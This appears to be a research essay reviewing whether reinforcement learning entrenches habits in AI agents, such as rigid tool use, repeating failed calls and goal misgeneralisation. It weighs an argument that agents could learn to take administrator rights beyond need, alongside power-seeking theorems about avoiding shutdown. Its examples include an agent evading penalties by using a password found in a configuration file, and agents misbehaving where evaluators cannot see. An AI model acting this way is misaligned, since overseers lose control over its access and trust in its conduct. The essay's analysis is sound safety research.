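The table also shows why a model might reasonably learn to think for a long time. Compared with the 2,000-token limit, unlimited reasoning gained 44 points on the original problems and lost 22 on the altered ones. A model that had to use the same setting for every problem would therefore do better with no limit unless more than two thirds of its problems were altered. Few users have such a workload. A better model would adjust its effort to the problem, but a model that can't tell the two kinds apart is right to treat every problem as hard.

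### Before and after reinforcement learning

Comparing a model with extended reasoning on and off shows the effect of long reasoning, but not of reinforcement learning, because the weights are the same in both modes. Jang and colleagues call the models without extended reasoning "base" models, but most of these models had already been post-trained.

Some of their other comparisons are closer to a before-and-after test. DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V3 were built from the same pretrained network, but R1 had far more reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. Open-Reasoner-Zero and Absolute Zero Reasoner both come from the Qwen2.5 family, and both were trained with rewards for answers that a program could check. The figures are again percentages of single attempts.

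| Comparison model | Reinforcement-trained model | Altered AIME | Altered MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek R1 | 46 → 40 | 47 → 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open-Reasoner-Zero | 51 → 43 | 38 → 41 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Absolute Zero Reasoner | 51 → 33 | 38 → 23 |

The margins of error are between four and eight points, so only Absolute Zero Reasoner is clearly worse. It also seemed to understand the altered conditions less often, which may explain much of the drop. A larger version of Open-Reasoner-Zero did slightly better than its comparison model on the altered AIME problems. R1 scored 51% and V3 scored 54% on the trivial puzzles, while R1 scored 52% and V3 scored 50% on Kim and colleagues' medical questions.

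These reinforcement-trained models don't do consistently worse than their counterparts, as one would expect them to if reinforcement learning strongly entrenched familiar methods. The comparisons are rough, because the counterparts are related models that may differ from the reinforcement-trained models' exact starting points. The tests also score only the answers, so they would not detect a model's switch from a short correct solution to a long correct one.

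### Why a model might take the long route

At least three things could produce a needlessly long solution. The familiar method may have appeared very often in the model's pretraining data, the model may be imitating its prompt, or training may have rewarded correct answers without penalizing length.

Fascendini and colleagues can isolate the first explanation to some extent, because they measured how well each model remembered each riddle. Reinforcement learning could have strengthened a habit of looking for tricks, but it probably doesn't explain why a model memorized one riddle and not another. Wang and colleagues can isolate the second, because they changed only the conversation, not the weights. Haq and colleagues could have done the same if their step count had been more sensitive. The medical tests can't separate the explanations, because they vary neither the model's past exposure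 nor its training.

The effect of an uncharged reward is easy to calculate. Suppose a long method takes 2,000 tokens and is right 99% of the time, while a short one takes 100 tokens and is right 97% of the time. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and a charge of c per token, the short method earns more when

0.97 − 100c > 0.99 − 2,000c

which means that c must exceed 0.02/1,900, or about 0.00001. With no charge, the long method earns more, and training favours it even though it costs twenty times as much for two extra correct answers in a hundred. If both methods are always right, the one that was more common at the start can take over, as in Geodesic's simulations.

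The long method isn't a mistake under such a reward. To test whether a model uses it out of true habit, an experimenter would have to train copies of the model with and without a penalty for length, then give both the same critical problems. None of the studies above did this. Jang and colleagues came closest, but they limited the reasoning of an already trained model and did not change what it had learned to do.

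The same calculation applies to tool use. An agent might search the web for a fact already in its prompt, or run a program to add two small numbers. If the reward counts only the final answer and the tool makes errors slightly rarer, training will favour the unnecessary call. These studies didn't count needless tool calls, so we can't estimate from them how common the habit is. It matters more for questions of power than long-windedness does, because extra reasoning takes time and money, but an agent that routinely calls tools it doesn't need also needs permission to use them.

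## Whether agents drop a tactic that has stopped working

An agent can finish its task despite an unnecessary tool call, but it cannot solve an extinction problem with its practised method. That failure also gives it a reason to try something else, and most of Crooks and McNeil's students then found the short method. Language-model agents switch less reliably, though some of their apparent persistence with a failed method has other explanations.

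### Switching between groups of tools

*Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a card-sorting test from psychology in which the sorting rule changes without warning. In the main version, an agent handles 90 scheduling requests in one session. It has three groups of five tools for finding a free time slot. The tools have different names but do the same job, and only one group works at a time. Tools from the other groups return only a failure message.

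Group A worked for the first 15 requests and group B for the next 25. Ye then copied the session into three branches. In one, A started working again. In another, group C worked for the first time. In the third, the control, B kept working. After request 65, Ye split each of the two non-control branches again in the same way. Ye ran this whole tree 16 times for each of four models.

An agent completes a request if it calls at least one working tool and all the supporting tools it needs, without taking any action the user hasn't asked for. The table shows the share of requests completed between the second change and the third.

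| Model | B keeps working | A works again | C works for the first time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 94% | 75% | 66% |
| mimo-v2.5 | 100% | 99% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 74% | 39% |

Every model did worst when it had to switch to C. Avoiding C was partly reasonable, since any earlier attempt to use it had failed. Gemini also missed a fifth of the requests in the control, where nothing had changed, so its misses after a change may not all be due to the change.

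GPT-5.5 coped best, though it mostly kept calling the working group and added tools from the others rather than switching cleanly from one group to another. Ye measured the share of periods between two changes in which an agent called the same combination of groups on every request. This share was 9% for GPT-5.5, 50% for DeepSeek, and 66% for both mimo and Gemini.

This makes Ye's main score, set-shifting accuracy, easy to misread. It multiplies together the share of slot-finding calls that went to the working group after each change:

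Φ = s₁ × s₂ × … × s_K

An agent that always calls both a working tool and a failing one has a share of 0.5, so it scores 0.25 after two changes even if it completes every request. GPT-5.5 scored 0.27 when A started working again and 0.28 in the control. Its low score therefore comes more from redundant calls than from trouble switching.

Ye also told the agents to reuse whichever tool had last succeeded, to switch groups as soon as it failed, and to avoid mixing groups. Over eight runs per model, these instructions raised GPT-5.5's average accuracy from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. Much of GPT-5.5's gain probably came from the instruction not to mix groups, since it had already been completing most requests. DeepSeek's gain looks more like the effect of Luchins's "Don't be blind" instruction. When C was the working group, DeepSeek had failed to call it at all on 36% of requests,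 but with the new instructions it always called C. The instructions barely helped mimo (0.13 to 0.15) or Gemini (0.25 to 0.32).

An agent can persist with a habit only if it has formed one. Ye counted an agent as settled on B if at least 80% of its slot-finding calls went to B during the five requests before the second change. DeepSeek had settled in 12 of 16 runs and Gemini in 10. When these two models later failed to use C, they nearly always went back to B. GPT-5.5 and mimo had each settled in only two runs, so mimo's failures look more like trouble learning which tools work than like entrenchment.

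Even the clearer failures may have done the user little harm. In one run, DeepSeek used only group A from the start and ignored both changes. At request 41 its reasoning read "All failed. Afternoon: 1:30 PM with Room 2A. Draft." It had taken the time from a supporting tool that compares time zones. With Ye's instruction, DeepSeek searched on the same request until it found a working tool in group C, then proposed the same time and room. If this was common, some of the apparent rigidity was a sensible decision not to search, because a working tool would have saved the agent no effort.

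The differences between models don't seem to depend on the agent program, since Ye saw the same patterns in a small replication with a different one. Claude Opus 4.8, tested in six runs, behaved like GPT-5.5 when C first worked. It completed 99% of requests, though only 34% of its slot-finding calls went to C.

### Changes that produce no error

Ye's agents saw their calls fail, but Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, studied changes that produce no such warning. They built a calendar, a task list and a mail service, each in two versions that differ in one detail. For example, one version of the calendar stores participants under "attendees" and the other under "guests". If an agent uses the wrong name, the calendar accepts the request and stores an event with no participants.

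Six models did a final task under three conditions: with no earlier task, after a similar task on the same version, and after one on the other version. Each model's weights did not change, so the earlier task must have caused any difference between conditions.

In one set of tests, the documentation gave the range of a value, such as a priority from 1 to 4, but not which end was highest. Agents succeeded 63% of the time with no experience, 100% with valid experience and 23% with outdated experience. This is weak evidence of a bad habit, because the user had told the agents what the numbers meant in the earlier task and nothing indicated that the meaning had changed.

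The better evidence comes from cases where the tool's current definition, which the agent receives with every request, listed the new name. Agents without experience nearly always succeeded, while those with out-of-date experience succeeded only 49% of the time. One agent noticed that a field had disappeared from the definition but used the field anyway, reasoning, "The tool accepted duration_minutes before. I'll do the same."

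More practice made this worse, as it had with the water jars. The success rate after a change fell from 46% with one earlier task to 33% with three and 26% with ten. When nothing had changed, agents succeeded at least 97% of the time, regardless of how many earlier tasks they had done.

Announcing that the service had been updated raised success only from 46% to 50%. An instruction to read the documentation raised it to 99% when the instruction came with the final request and the documentation contained the answer. The same instruction lowered success to 29% when it came at the start of the conversation. In that case, nearly all agents followed it during the earlier task, but only 4% did during the final one.

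Whether such checks are worthwhile depends on how often tools change. When nothing had changed, the instruction to read the documentation raised average model calls per task from 2.9 to 3.6. If one task in a hundred followed a silent change, the agent would make about 70 extra calls per hundred tasks and avoid about half a failure, or roughly 130 extra calls for each failure avoided. That may be worth it for bank transfers but not for calendar entries. The extra calls are no reason to ignore a definition already in front of the agent, since reading it requires none.

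Agents can also pick up good habits from a transcript, the record of the session that a model rereads at each step. When Xu and colleagues replaced the agent's own earlier task with one they had written, in which the agent checks its result, the agents copied the check and success after a change rose from 46% to 88%. A test that uses invented conversations, as MemTrapBench does, may therefore misrepresent how rigid agents are in practice.

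### Repeating a call that has just failed

Some agents repeat a call immediately after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, studied this in six small language models, with between 135 million and 1.7 billion weights. Gumaan took a faulty call and compared how likely the model was to write it before and after the transcript showed it failing:

G = log p(call before the failure) − log p(call after the failure)

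G was negative for all six models, which means that the failure made the call more likely. On average, each token of the failed call became 2.8 times as likely. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 6% to 54%.

A failed call leaves both its own text, which the model can copy, and an error message in the transcript. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error with a neutral acknowledgement that didn't indicate whether the call had worked. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the increase. The error message made little difference, though in simulated office tasks it made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it named the tool and the argument again.

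This suggests replacing the failed call in the transcript with a short description of what went wrong. Gumaan tested this with greedy decoding, in which the model always writes its most probable next token. When the failed call was left in, the six models repeated it exactly in 19% of cases overall. With the description instead, five models never repeated it, and the sixth did so in 2% of cases. But most of the original repetition came from the three SmolLM2 models, which had repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, while the other three had done so in 3% or fewer.

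Gumaan had written these faulty calls, and none of the models would have produced them on their own under greedy decoding. In a second experiment, a model with 500 million parameters worked freely on 24 tasks and made its own mistakes.

| Treatment of a failed call | Failed calls that exactly repeat an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the call and the error | 31% | 42% |
| Keep both and tell the model not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
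| Replace the call with a description | 16% | 33% |
| Keep both and block exact repeats | 8% | 42% |
| Delete the failed attempt | 80% | 33% |

With so few tasks, the drop from 31% to 16% could be due to chance, but the increase to 80% is too large for that. Deleting the failed attempt puts the model back in the situation that produced it, and under greedy decoding it makes the same mistake again. So the weights alone can cause repetition, even with nothing in the transcript to copy. For the model's own mistakes, keeping the record was much better than deleting it, even though a record of failure also makes the model more likely to copy mistakes it wouldn't otherwise have made.

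Copying seems to weaken as models grow. In Gumaan's tests, the larger models in each family had the smaller increase. Schmied and colleagues saw the same trend in Gemma2. The version with 27 billion parameters chose the button that appeared most often in its history 14% of the time, far less often than the smallest version did.

Larger models can have the opposite fault of not repeating a failed call when a second try should work. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, gave models temporary errors, such as a dropped connection, after which the same call should work. Five of six open models with 7 to 35 billion weights repeated the call in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then added a message that restated the error and advised the model whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success on visible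 errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion weights and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion.

### What earlier rewards leave behind

The effect of reward is easier to isolate in small game-playing agents trained from scratch, because they have no pretraining and the ones described here have no transcript. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

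In another of their games, the agent needed keys to open chests and earned rewards only for opening chests. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where every key was useful. When the researchers then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half were useless.

These agents had never had a reason to learn anything else. In CoinRun, running to the right and running to the coin had always earned the same reward during training. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the error. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original result and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere. As in the locked-chest game, training has to include cases where the old tactic fails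 and another one earns the reward.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes. Twelve learned a single goal, such as a red cross, and the other 96 went on to train on a second one. The researchers then put each agent in mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested all 276 pairs of 24 objects, including colours and shapes that had never been goals.

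After training on the second goal, agents were still drawn to the colour and shape of the first. If the two goals shared a feature, agents became more drawn to it, and the second goal's new feature gained less appeal than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain this with a method they call latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by ten numbers instead of its 4.8 million weights and simulates how rewards would change them. In the simplest version, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the agent pursues an object that is alone in the maze with probability

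p = eᵛ / (1 + eᵛ)

Training raises the goal's value to a fixed level and divides the increase between the goal's two features. Suppose the level is 1, every feature starts at zero, and the agent learns all features equally fast.

| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

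After the first stage, the agent already values a red cross at 0.5 because it is red. The second stage adds another 0.5, half of it to red. The agent ends up valuing the red cross at 1 and the red diamond, its old goal, at 1.25, so it would still usually choose the diamond if both were present. Nothing corrects this, because the old goal never appears during the second stage. In the full model, an unrewarded object that appears alongside the goal tends to lose value, so putting the old goal in the maze without a reward should weaken the preference.

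The full model also allows for some features being easier to learn than others. Brown and Young fitted it to 298 agents, including some that had trained with unrewarded objects in the maze. It identified the preferred object in 88% of the pairs where an agent had a clear preference. A version that used only the last stage of training was right in 77%, so earlier rewards clearly matter. But a version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87%. Order made a difference when two goals shared a feature, but overall it mattered far less than which goals the agent had trained on. This gives little support to the idea that the earliest rewards have a special influence.

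Brown and Young say these effects are consistent with plasticity loss. But their agents often recovered quickly when the goal changed, and the simple model above produces the same pattern in an agent that has lost no ability to learn. The evidence comes from one small network design and one training algorithm, with a single run for each training sequence.

### Transcript, base model or reinforcement learning

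A deployed agent that keeps using a failing tool might be copying its transcript, following a preference it learned in pretraining, or repeating what reinforcement learning rewarded. An experimenter can test the first explanation by giving the same model the same task with and without the earlier session, as Xu and colleagues did. *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents* (2026) uses a similar comparison and finds that, in identical situations, agents with longer histories imitate their own earlier responses more. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) traces at least 70% of the errors in multi-turn conversations to the model's earlier responses.

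The experimenter has to give the same transcript to the model before and after reinforcement learning to separate its effects from those of pretraining. When Schmied and colleagues did this, they found that reinforcement learning had reduced copying. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* uses reinforcement learning as a remedy, with a reward based on the answer the model gives when it receives all the information at once. So an agent that copies its transcript after reinforcement learning may be doing so despite that training.

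Most tests of deployed models make neither comparison. Ye compared finished models that differ in their pretraining and in every later stage. DeepSeek used the same weights in every run but settled on different groups of tools, so events within each run must have determined which habit it formed. Its tendency to form a habit probably came from its weights, but the test can't show whether pretraining or reinforcement learning produced that tendency.

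Starting a new session should remove a habit that comes only from the transcript, unless the agent keeps notes. Xu and colleagues had agents write a memory file after the earlier task, and 60% to 73% of these files recorded the name or value that was about to go out of date. An agent that once needed administrator rights and wrote that down might likewise keep requesting them in later sessions, even after an ordinary account was enough.

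## The argument from rewarded habits to excess power, and its critics

An agent that keeps requesting administrator rights because it once needed them has excess power, even if it does nothing with them. Reinforcement learning might cause the same thing more widely, by making the taking of access a habit that the agent brings to every task. The argument that it will do so has five premises:

1. Training often rewards attempts in which the agent gains access or resources.
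2. The reward charges nothing for taking more than the task needs.
3. The agent seldom tries tactics that need less.
4. The habit carries over to settings outside training.
5. Later training does not remove it.

Premises 1 to 3 explain how an agent could acquire the habit, and premises 4 and 5 explain why the agent would still have it after deployment.

### Power valued for its own sake

The idea goes back to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, whose 2020 essay series *AGI safety from first principles* distinguished three ways AIs might end up with power over people. They might pursue power as a means to other goals, pursue it for its own sake, or gain it without aiming at it, for example because people gave it to them. Ngo observed that most of the debate had been about power as a means. He thought power as a final goal was also important, though few people had explored it.

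In a footnote to *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Carlsmith (2021) took up the suggestion, writing that an agent might be intrinsically motivated to gain power because power was correlated with good performance during training. He referred readers to Ngo for discussion, then set the possibility aside to concentrate on power as a means to other goals.

The suggestion could describe either a goal or a routine. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, say that a policy plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. An agent with power as a goal in this sense would look for kinds of power it never had in training, while an agent with a routine would just open each session by requesting administrator rights, as it had done many times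 before. The five premises support the routine much better than the goal, because they amount only to the claim that training rewarded certain actions.

### Power sought by calculation

The better-known argument is instrumental convergence, the thesis that agents with very different goals will find the same means useful. Carlsmith applies it to advanced systems that plan and understand their strategic situation. He argues that if such a system sometimes plans in pursuit of problematic objectives, people should expect by default that it will also seek power in ways its designers didn't intend. Power is useful for almost any objective, and the system can recognize this, so it could seek power without ever having been rewarded for doing so.

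Alex Turner and colleagues proved theorems that make part of this argument precise. In a toy case, an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to shutdown, which is a single outcome, and the other to a room from which the agent can reach any one of nine outcomes. If the ten outcomes get their values at random, the best one is behind the second door nine times out of ten. The theorems extend this kind of counting to a large class of environments, in which most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open.

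Turner later criticised the use of these results to predict what trained agents will do. The theorems are about optimal policies, while reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations led to reward and may never produce an agent that maximises reward. In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to partly close this gap. Training rewards constrain how an agent values the outcomes it met in training, but not how it values others. If the agent has learned a random goal from among those that fit its training, the counting argument applies to the new outcomes, and the agent will probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. Their argument still assumes that the agent has a goal and pursues it competently.

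*Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's distinction between two theses. The first is that power is useful across a relevant range of goals. The second, stronger thesis adds that superintelligent agents will actually pursue it. The theorems mainly support the first thesis, and Turner's criticism concerns the step from usefulness to behaviour. The habit argument instead infers behaviour from what training reinforced, so his criticism does not undermine it, and the two even have the same starting point.

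The two routes can be hard to tell apart during training. The behavioural selection model is a hypothesis that a pattern of thought gains influence over an agent to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets it reinforced. A habit of requesting administrator rights and a calculation that those rights would help can produce the same requests, and so receive the same rewards. Which one grows then depends on other factors, such as how common each was after pretraining and how much reasoning it takes. The habit is quicker on familiar tasks, so a penalty for long reasoning would favour it there, but the calculation has the advantage on unfamiliar tasks because it can find useful kinds of access that no habit covers. An agent could therefore start by calculating that access is useful and end up seeking it out of habit, which is one way that access could become something like a goal in itself.

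### Does training reward access?

Carlsmith's main example of training that rewards control over resources is a simulated game of hide-and-seek between two teams of OpenAI-trained agents. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrance to their room with movable boxes. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room. In another version, the hiders locked every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

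So reinforcement can teach agents to take control of objects that carry no reward of their own. But the hiders needed that control to win, so it wasn't excess power. It would be if they kept locking up ramps after the seekers had left the game. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to open chests, and those agents did something close to this when they collected keys they could no longer use.

Access doesn't even have to cause success in order to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology for how the average level of a trait changes under selection. For a policy facing a single task, it can be written as

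ΔT = Cov(s, w)

Here T is the share of attempts that show the trait, s is 1 for an attempt that shows it and 0 for one that doesn't, and w is the factor by which an update multiplies the probability of that attempt. Cov is the covariance, which is positive if attempts with the trait tend to have a higher w than average.

Suppose an agent takes broad access in 20% of its attempts and succeeds in half of all its attempts. An update raises the probability of each successful attempt by 10% and lowers that of each failed attempt by 10%. If 80% of the broad-access attempts succeed, their probability grows by 6% on average, and broad access rises from 20% to 21.2% of attempts. The calculation is the same whether or not the access helped. For example, an agent that sometimes examines a system thoroughly might both succeed more often and pick up more permissions in those attempts.

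*Trait Hitchhiking* tested this with a small simulated policy trained with GRPO. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the paper varied how strongly a separate trait correlated with that quality. Positively correlated traits became more common, negatively correlated ones became rarer, and the equation closely matched the changes. The first premise can therefore be weaker than it looks, since access only has to correlate with success. But if broad and narrow attempts succeed equally often, the covariance between broad access and success is zero, and any drift towards broad access has to come from something else, such as the advantage that common tactics have over rare ones.

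### Does the reward charge for excess?

Under RLVR, taking administrator rights doesn't reduce an agent's reward unless the developer includes a term for permissions. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models an extreme version of this, in which each generation copies only the agents that took the rewarded action. In some situations, agents must choose between an action that serves the task and one that respects a standard of conduct. In a sandbox that rewards only the task action, selection favours agents that always take it over agents with any other policy. The agents' original objectives make no difference, because selection acts only on behaviour.

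That outcome is fragile in the same model. If people reward the task in some generations and good conduct in others, an agent that always chooses the task leaves no copies the first time conduct is rewarded. In real training, by contrast, one bad score only makes an action somewhat less likely. The model is about conflicts between task and conduct, so it applies when narrow access makes the task harder, for instance because the agent has to ask for permissions one at a time. When narrow access is no obstacle, selection for the task doesn't favour broad access in this way.

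Developers can make this premise false more easily than the other four. System logs record permissions, so a program can count them, which is much easier than measuring flattery or motives. Deciding how much access each task needed is harder than counting permissions.

### Does the agent try anything simpler?

If an agent never tries an ordinary account, it can't learn from its rewards that one would have been enough. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* makes the same point about motives. In the simulation from *Trait Hitchhiking*, a trait stays at zero if no action displays it, however strongly it is correlated with reward.

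But an agent that never requests administrator rights can't acquire the habit of requesting them either. What the model learned before reinforcement learning determines whether it rarely requests broad permissions or narrow ones. Some of the technical instructions in its pretraining data probably use administrator rights because that avoids errors, while a developer's demonstrations might use ordinary accounts throughout. So the premise could be true of some models and not others. A developer can check this by running the model on a few hundred tasks before reinforcement learning and counting the permissions it requests.

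### Would the habit spread and last?

Reinforced behaviour does carry over to new settings in small agents, as in the locked-chest game and Brown and Young's mazes, but in both cases the new settings closely resembled the training ones. A routine of requesting administrator rights might carry over from one server to another, but going on to acquire money or influence over people would be a much larger change in behaviour. An agent might make that change if it had learned power as a goal, but the routine alone would give it no reason to.

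The claim that later training leaves the habit in place is the weakest of the five, at least where developers know about the habit. They might weaken it by making a few per cent of the agent's training tasks fail whenever the agent takes broad access. The CoinRun agents' habit of running to the right weakened in the same way when the coin was sometimes placed elsewhere during training.

One reason for doubt, from Ngo and colleagues, is that an agent that understands how people evaluate it might respond to penalties by misbehaving in ways they don't notice, since those still earn reward. An agent penalised for requesting administrator rights, for example, might instead use a password it finds in a configuration file. That would require more flexibility than a routine normally has. An agent that finds a new way to get access whenever the old one is penalised is treating access as a goal, or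 is calculating.

### Training against power-seeking

Carlsmith also suggests that training could have the opposite effect, reinforcing habits of thought that steer away from seeking power. Training will presumably select strongly against visible power-seeking, and perhaps against thinking about it too, so these habits might form even if other misbehaviour persists. He imagines a system that runs an electrical grid and plans strategically to send electricity only to town A, when its designers wanted it to supply town B as well. The system has a bad objective, but it never considers plans that involve seeking power.

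Carlsmith doubts that this would be easy. The system would have an accurate picture of the world and would be planning towards a bad objective, yet it would have to consistently skip over useful options, which he calls "a delicate dance". He also considers a comparison suggested by Ben Garfinkel, that people rarely think about murdering anyone, perhaps because upbringing has reinforced the rule against it. Carlsmith replies that murder seldom serves most people's aims. Where it does, as it might for a sociopath in a very violent society, he expects people to consider it much more often.

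The chess experiments suggest that consistent skipping may be less delicate than he thinks, since skilled players overlooked a win they could recognise. However, those players already had a good solution, and far fewer were misled when the familiar move was a blunder. A habit of avoiding power might similarly hold as long as modest plans work, and fail when they don't. The tasks to worry about would then be those the agent can't complete with the access it has.

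### Is entrenchment neutral?

The main objection is that entrenchment preserves whichever tactic got ahead, whether it uses little power or too much. An agent that first succeeded with an ordinary account could keep using ordinary accounts for the same reason that another keeps using administrator rights. The simulations in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* were neutral in this way. Critics therefore argue that anyone who expects entrenchment to produce excess power has assumed that power-seeking tactics had a head start.

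The objection is correct about a single task. The best reply is that agents train on many tasks, and a tactic that works on all of them gets reinforced on all of them. Narrow tactics tend to be specific to one task, because the minimum access needed varies. One task may require permission to read a particular folder and another permission to restart a particular program, but getting broad access first works for both.

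Suppose an agent trains in 100 environments. In each one, it initially uses a narrow tactic specific to that environment 10% of the time and tries "get broad access first" 1% of the time. Both tactics always succeed and earn a reward of 1, and the other 89% of attempts fail. The average reward is 0.11, so each tactic has an advantage of 0.89. By the policy-gradient rule, each environment adds the product of probability and advantage to a tactic's logit. Crucially, this example assumes that all the environments share one logit for the broad tactic, while each narrow tactic has its own.

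| | Narrow tactic | Broad access first |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 10% | 1% |
| Logit update from one environment | 0.089 | 0.0089 |
| Environments that add to the logit | 1 | 100 |
| Total logit update in the first pass | 0.089 | 0.89 |
| Probability once failures are down to 1% | 0.15% | 99% |
| The same, if environments share nothing | 99% | 0.4% |

With sharing, the broad tactic overcomes a tenfold disadvantage and takes over almost completely, though it never earned more than the narrow ones. Without sharing, it nearly disappears. Everything depends on how much of what the agent learns in one environment carries over to the others. If τ is the fraction that carries over, n the number of environments, and p_b and p_n the starting probabilities of the broad and narrow tactics, the broad tactic's logit grows faster from the start when

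(1 + (n − 1)τ) · p_b > p_n

In this example, τ must exceed about 9%. If everything carries over, the condition is n · p_b > p_n, so 10 environments are enough for a tie. If the broad tactic started out ten times rarer, a tie would take 100 environments.

### What the formal models add

*Physics of RL* develops this kind of reasoning for reward-seeking. Its toy model divides attempts into those in which the agent reasons about what earns reward and those that rely on local skill, meaning whatever the agent has learned about one environment. The expected reward in an environment is

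J = p·g + (1 − p)·l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking, g is the average reward when the agent does it, and l is the average reward when it doesn't. The pressure on p is proportional to p(1 − p)(g − l). Reward-seeking therefore grows only while it earns more than local skill, and local skill is improving all the time. In a single environment, if reward-seeking is rare at first, local skill can catch up before it has spread. With many environments, reward-seeking gets a push from each one, while each local skill has to improve mostly on its own.

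In the model, the critical diversity is the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. It rises as the initial probability of reward-seeking falls, roughly following a straight line on a log-log plot. The same is true of the 100-environment example, where making the general tactic ten times rarer multiplies the required number of environments by ten. *Physics of RL* notes that much of its discussion could also apply to instrumental power-seeking, if power-seeking helps on enough of the training tasks.

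Seeking broad access fits the model less well than seeking reward does. Obtaining administrator rights never completes a task by itself, so the agent still needs the local skill of fixing the program or finding the file. Under the model, seeking broad access therefore becomes more common only if it raises the success rate, for example by preventing permission errors. Once the agent has learned to get the right permissions in each environment, broad access loses that advantage and its share stops growing. But the reward doesn't reverse the growth, so broad access can keep the share it has reached.

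Trait Selection Decomposition is an attempt to replace such toy models with measurements of training pressures. Apollo Research published the framework with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and the researchers checked it on several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments.

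Simple arithmetic makes that prediction plausible. If a developer spreads 100,000 attempts evenly over 10 environments, training has 10,000 attempts to refine a tactic that works in only one of them. With 1,000 environments, it has only 100 attempts to refine such a tactic, but still has all 100,000 to refine one that works everywhere. Developers probably won't give up varied training to prevent a habit of taking access, because varied training also teaches general skills.

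There is still little evidence that this happens in practice. *Physics of RL* describes its assumptions as unrealistic and calls for tests on small language models in which researchers can measure or set the quantities involved. The case it was built for is also uncertain, since vigji did not find the expected rise in reward-seeking in Olmo 3. Before relying much on the reply, researchers also need to measure in language models how much a habit of taking access carries over between environments (τ in the example).

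### The modest tactic can be general too

A defender of the neutrality objection can answer that "use the least access that works" is also a general tactic. It isn't tied to a particular folder or program, so success in one environment could reinforce it in all of them, just as it could reinforce using broad access. If the two tactics start out equally common and earn the same reward, generality gives both an advantage over more specific tactics, but it doesn't favour the one that gives the agent more power.

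The two general tactics aren't equally easy, though. An agent that takes broad access first doesn't have to know what the task needs. An agent that uses the least access has to guess, and when it guesses too low it has to try again. Suppose it guesses too low with probability q, and each retry costs d in expected reward, through lost time or a higher chance of failure. If the developer charges c for broad access, the modest tactic earns more when

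c > q × d

With a 30% chance of guessing too low and a penalty of 0.02 per retry, any penalty on access above 0.006 can make the modest tactic the better one. Varied training would then help to spread it. But if broad access starts out much more common, a small penalty may still work too slowly unless demonstrations first make the modest tactic more common.

A penalty for effort is a poor substitute. It favours the modest tactic when broad access takes extra steps to obtain, but retries take effort too. Where an agent can get administrator rights with one command, penalising long attempts increases d and makes broad access more attractive. Developers who penalise length to save computing time could therefore strengthen the habit unintentionally.

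### How far this is from catastrophe

Even if the argument succeeds and a developer's agents routinely take more access than they need, very little follows about the permanent loss of human control that worries many people who write about power-seeking. The philosopher David Thorstad makes this point against the power-seeking theorems. A tendency to keep options open, or to prefer more power to less, is much weaker than a tendency to disempower humanity, so an argument for the weaker tendency doesn't establish the stronger one.

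Christian Tarsney, another philosopher, is more sympathetic to instrumental convergence but also sees limits to what it predicts. He argued in 2025 that there is some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but that it is often impossible to say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one option might bring money and the other a larger network of contacts. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, because such power would serve almost any goal.

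Both points apply more strongly to habits. Current agents are far from having absolute power, and a habit formed on computer tasks gives no reason to expect them to pursue it. Carlsmith defines the dangerous kind of power-seeking as active efforts to gain and maintain power, and a habit of requesting administrator rights involves only gaining it. If the system's owner revoked the rights, the agent might request them again, but it would resist only if training had also rewarded resistance or it had some further goal that the rights served.

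A habit could still make other failures worse. An agent that already holds administrator rights can do more damage when it makes a mistake, and so can anyone who hijacks it with a malicious instruction. The agent could also do more damage if it later acquires a bad objective, because it would already have access that it would otherwise have had to obtain while people were watching.

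## What measurements show about training and power-related behaviour

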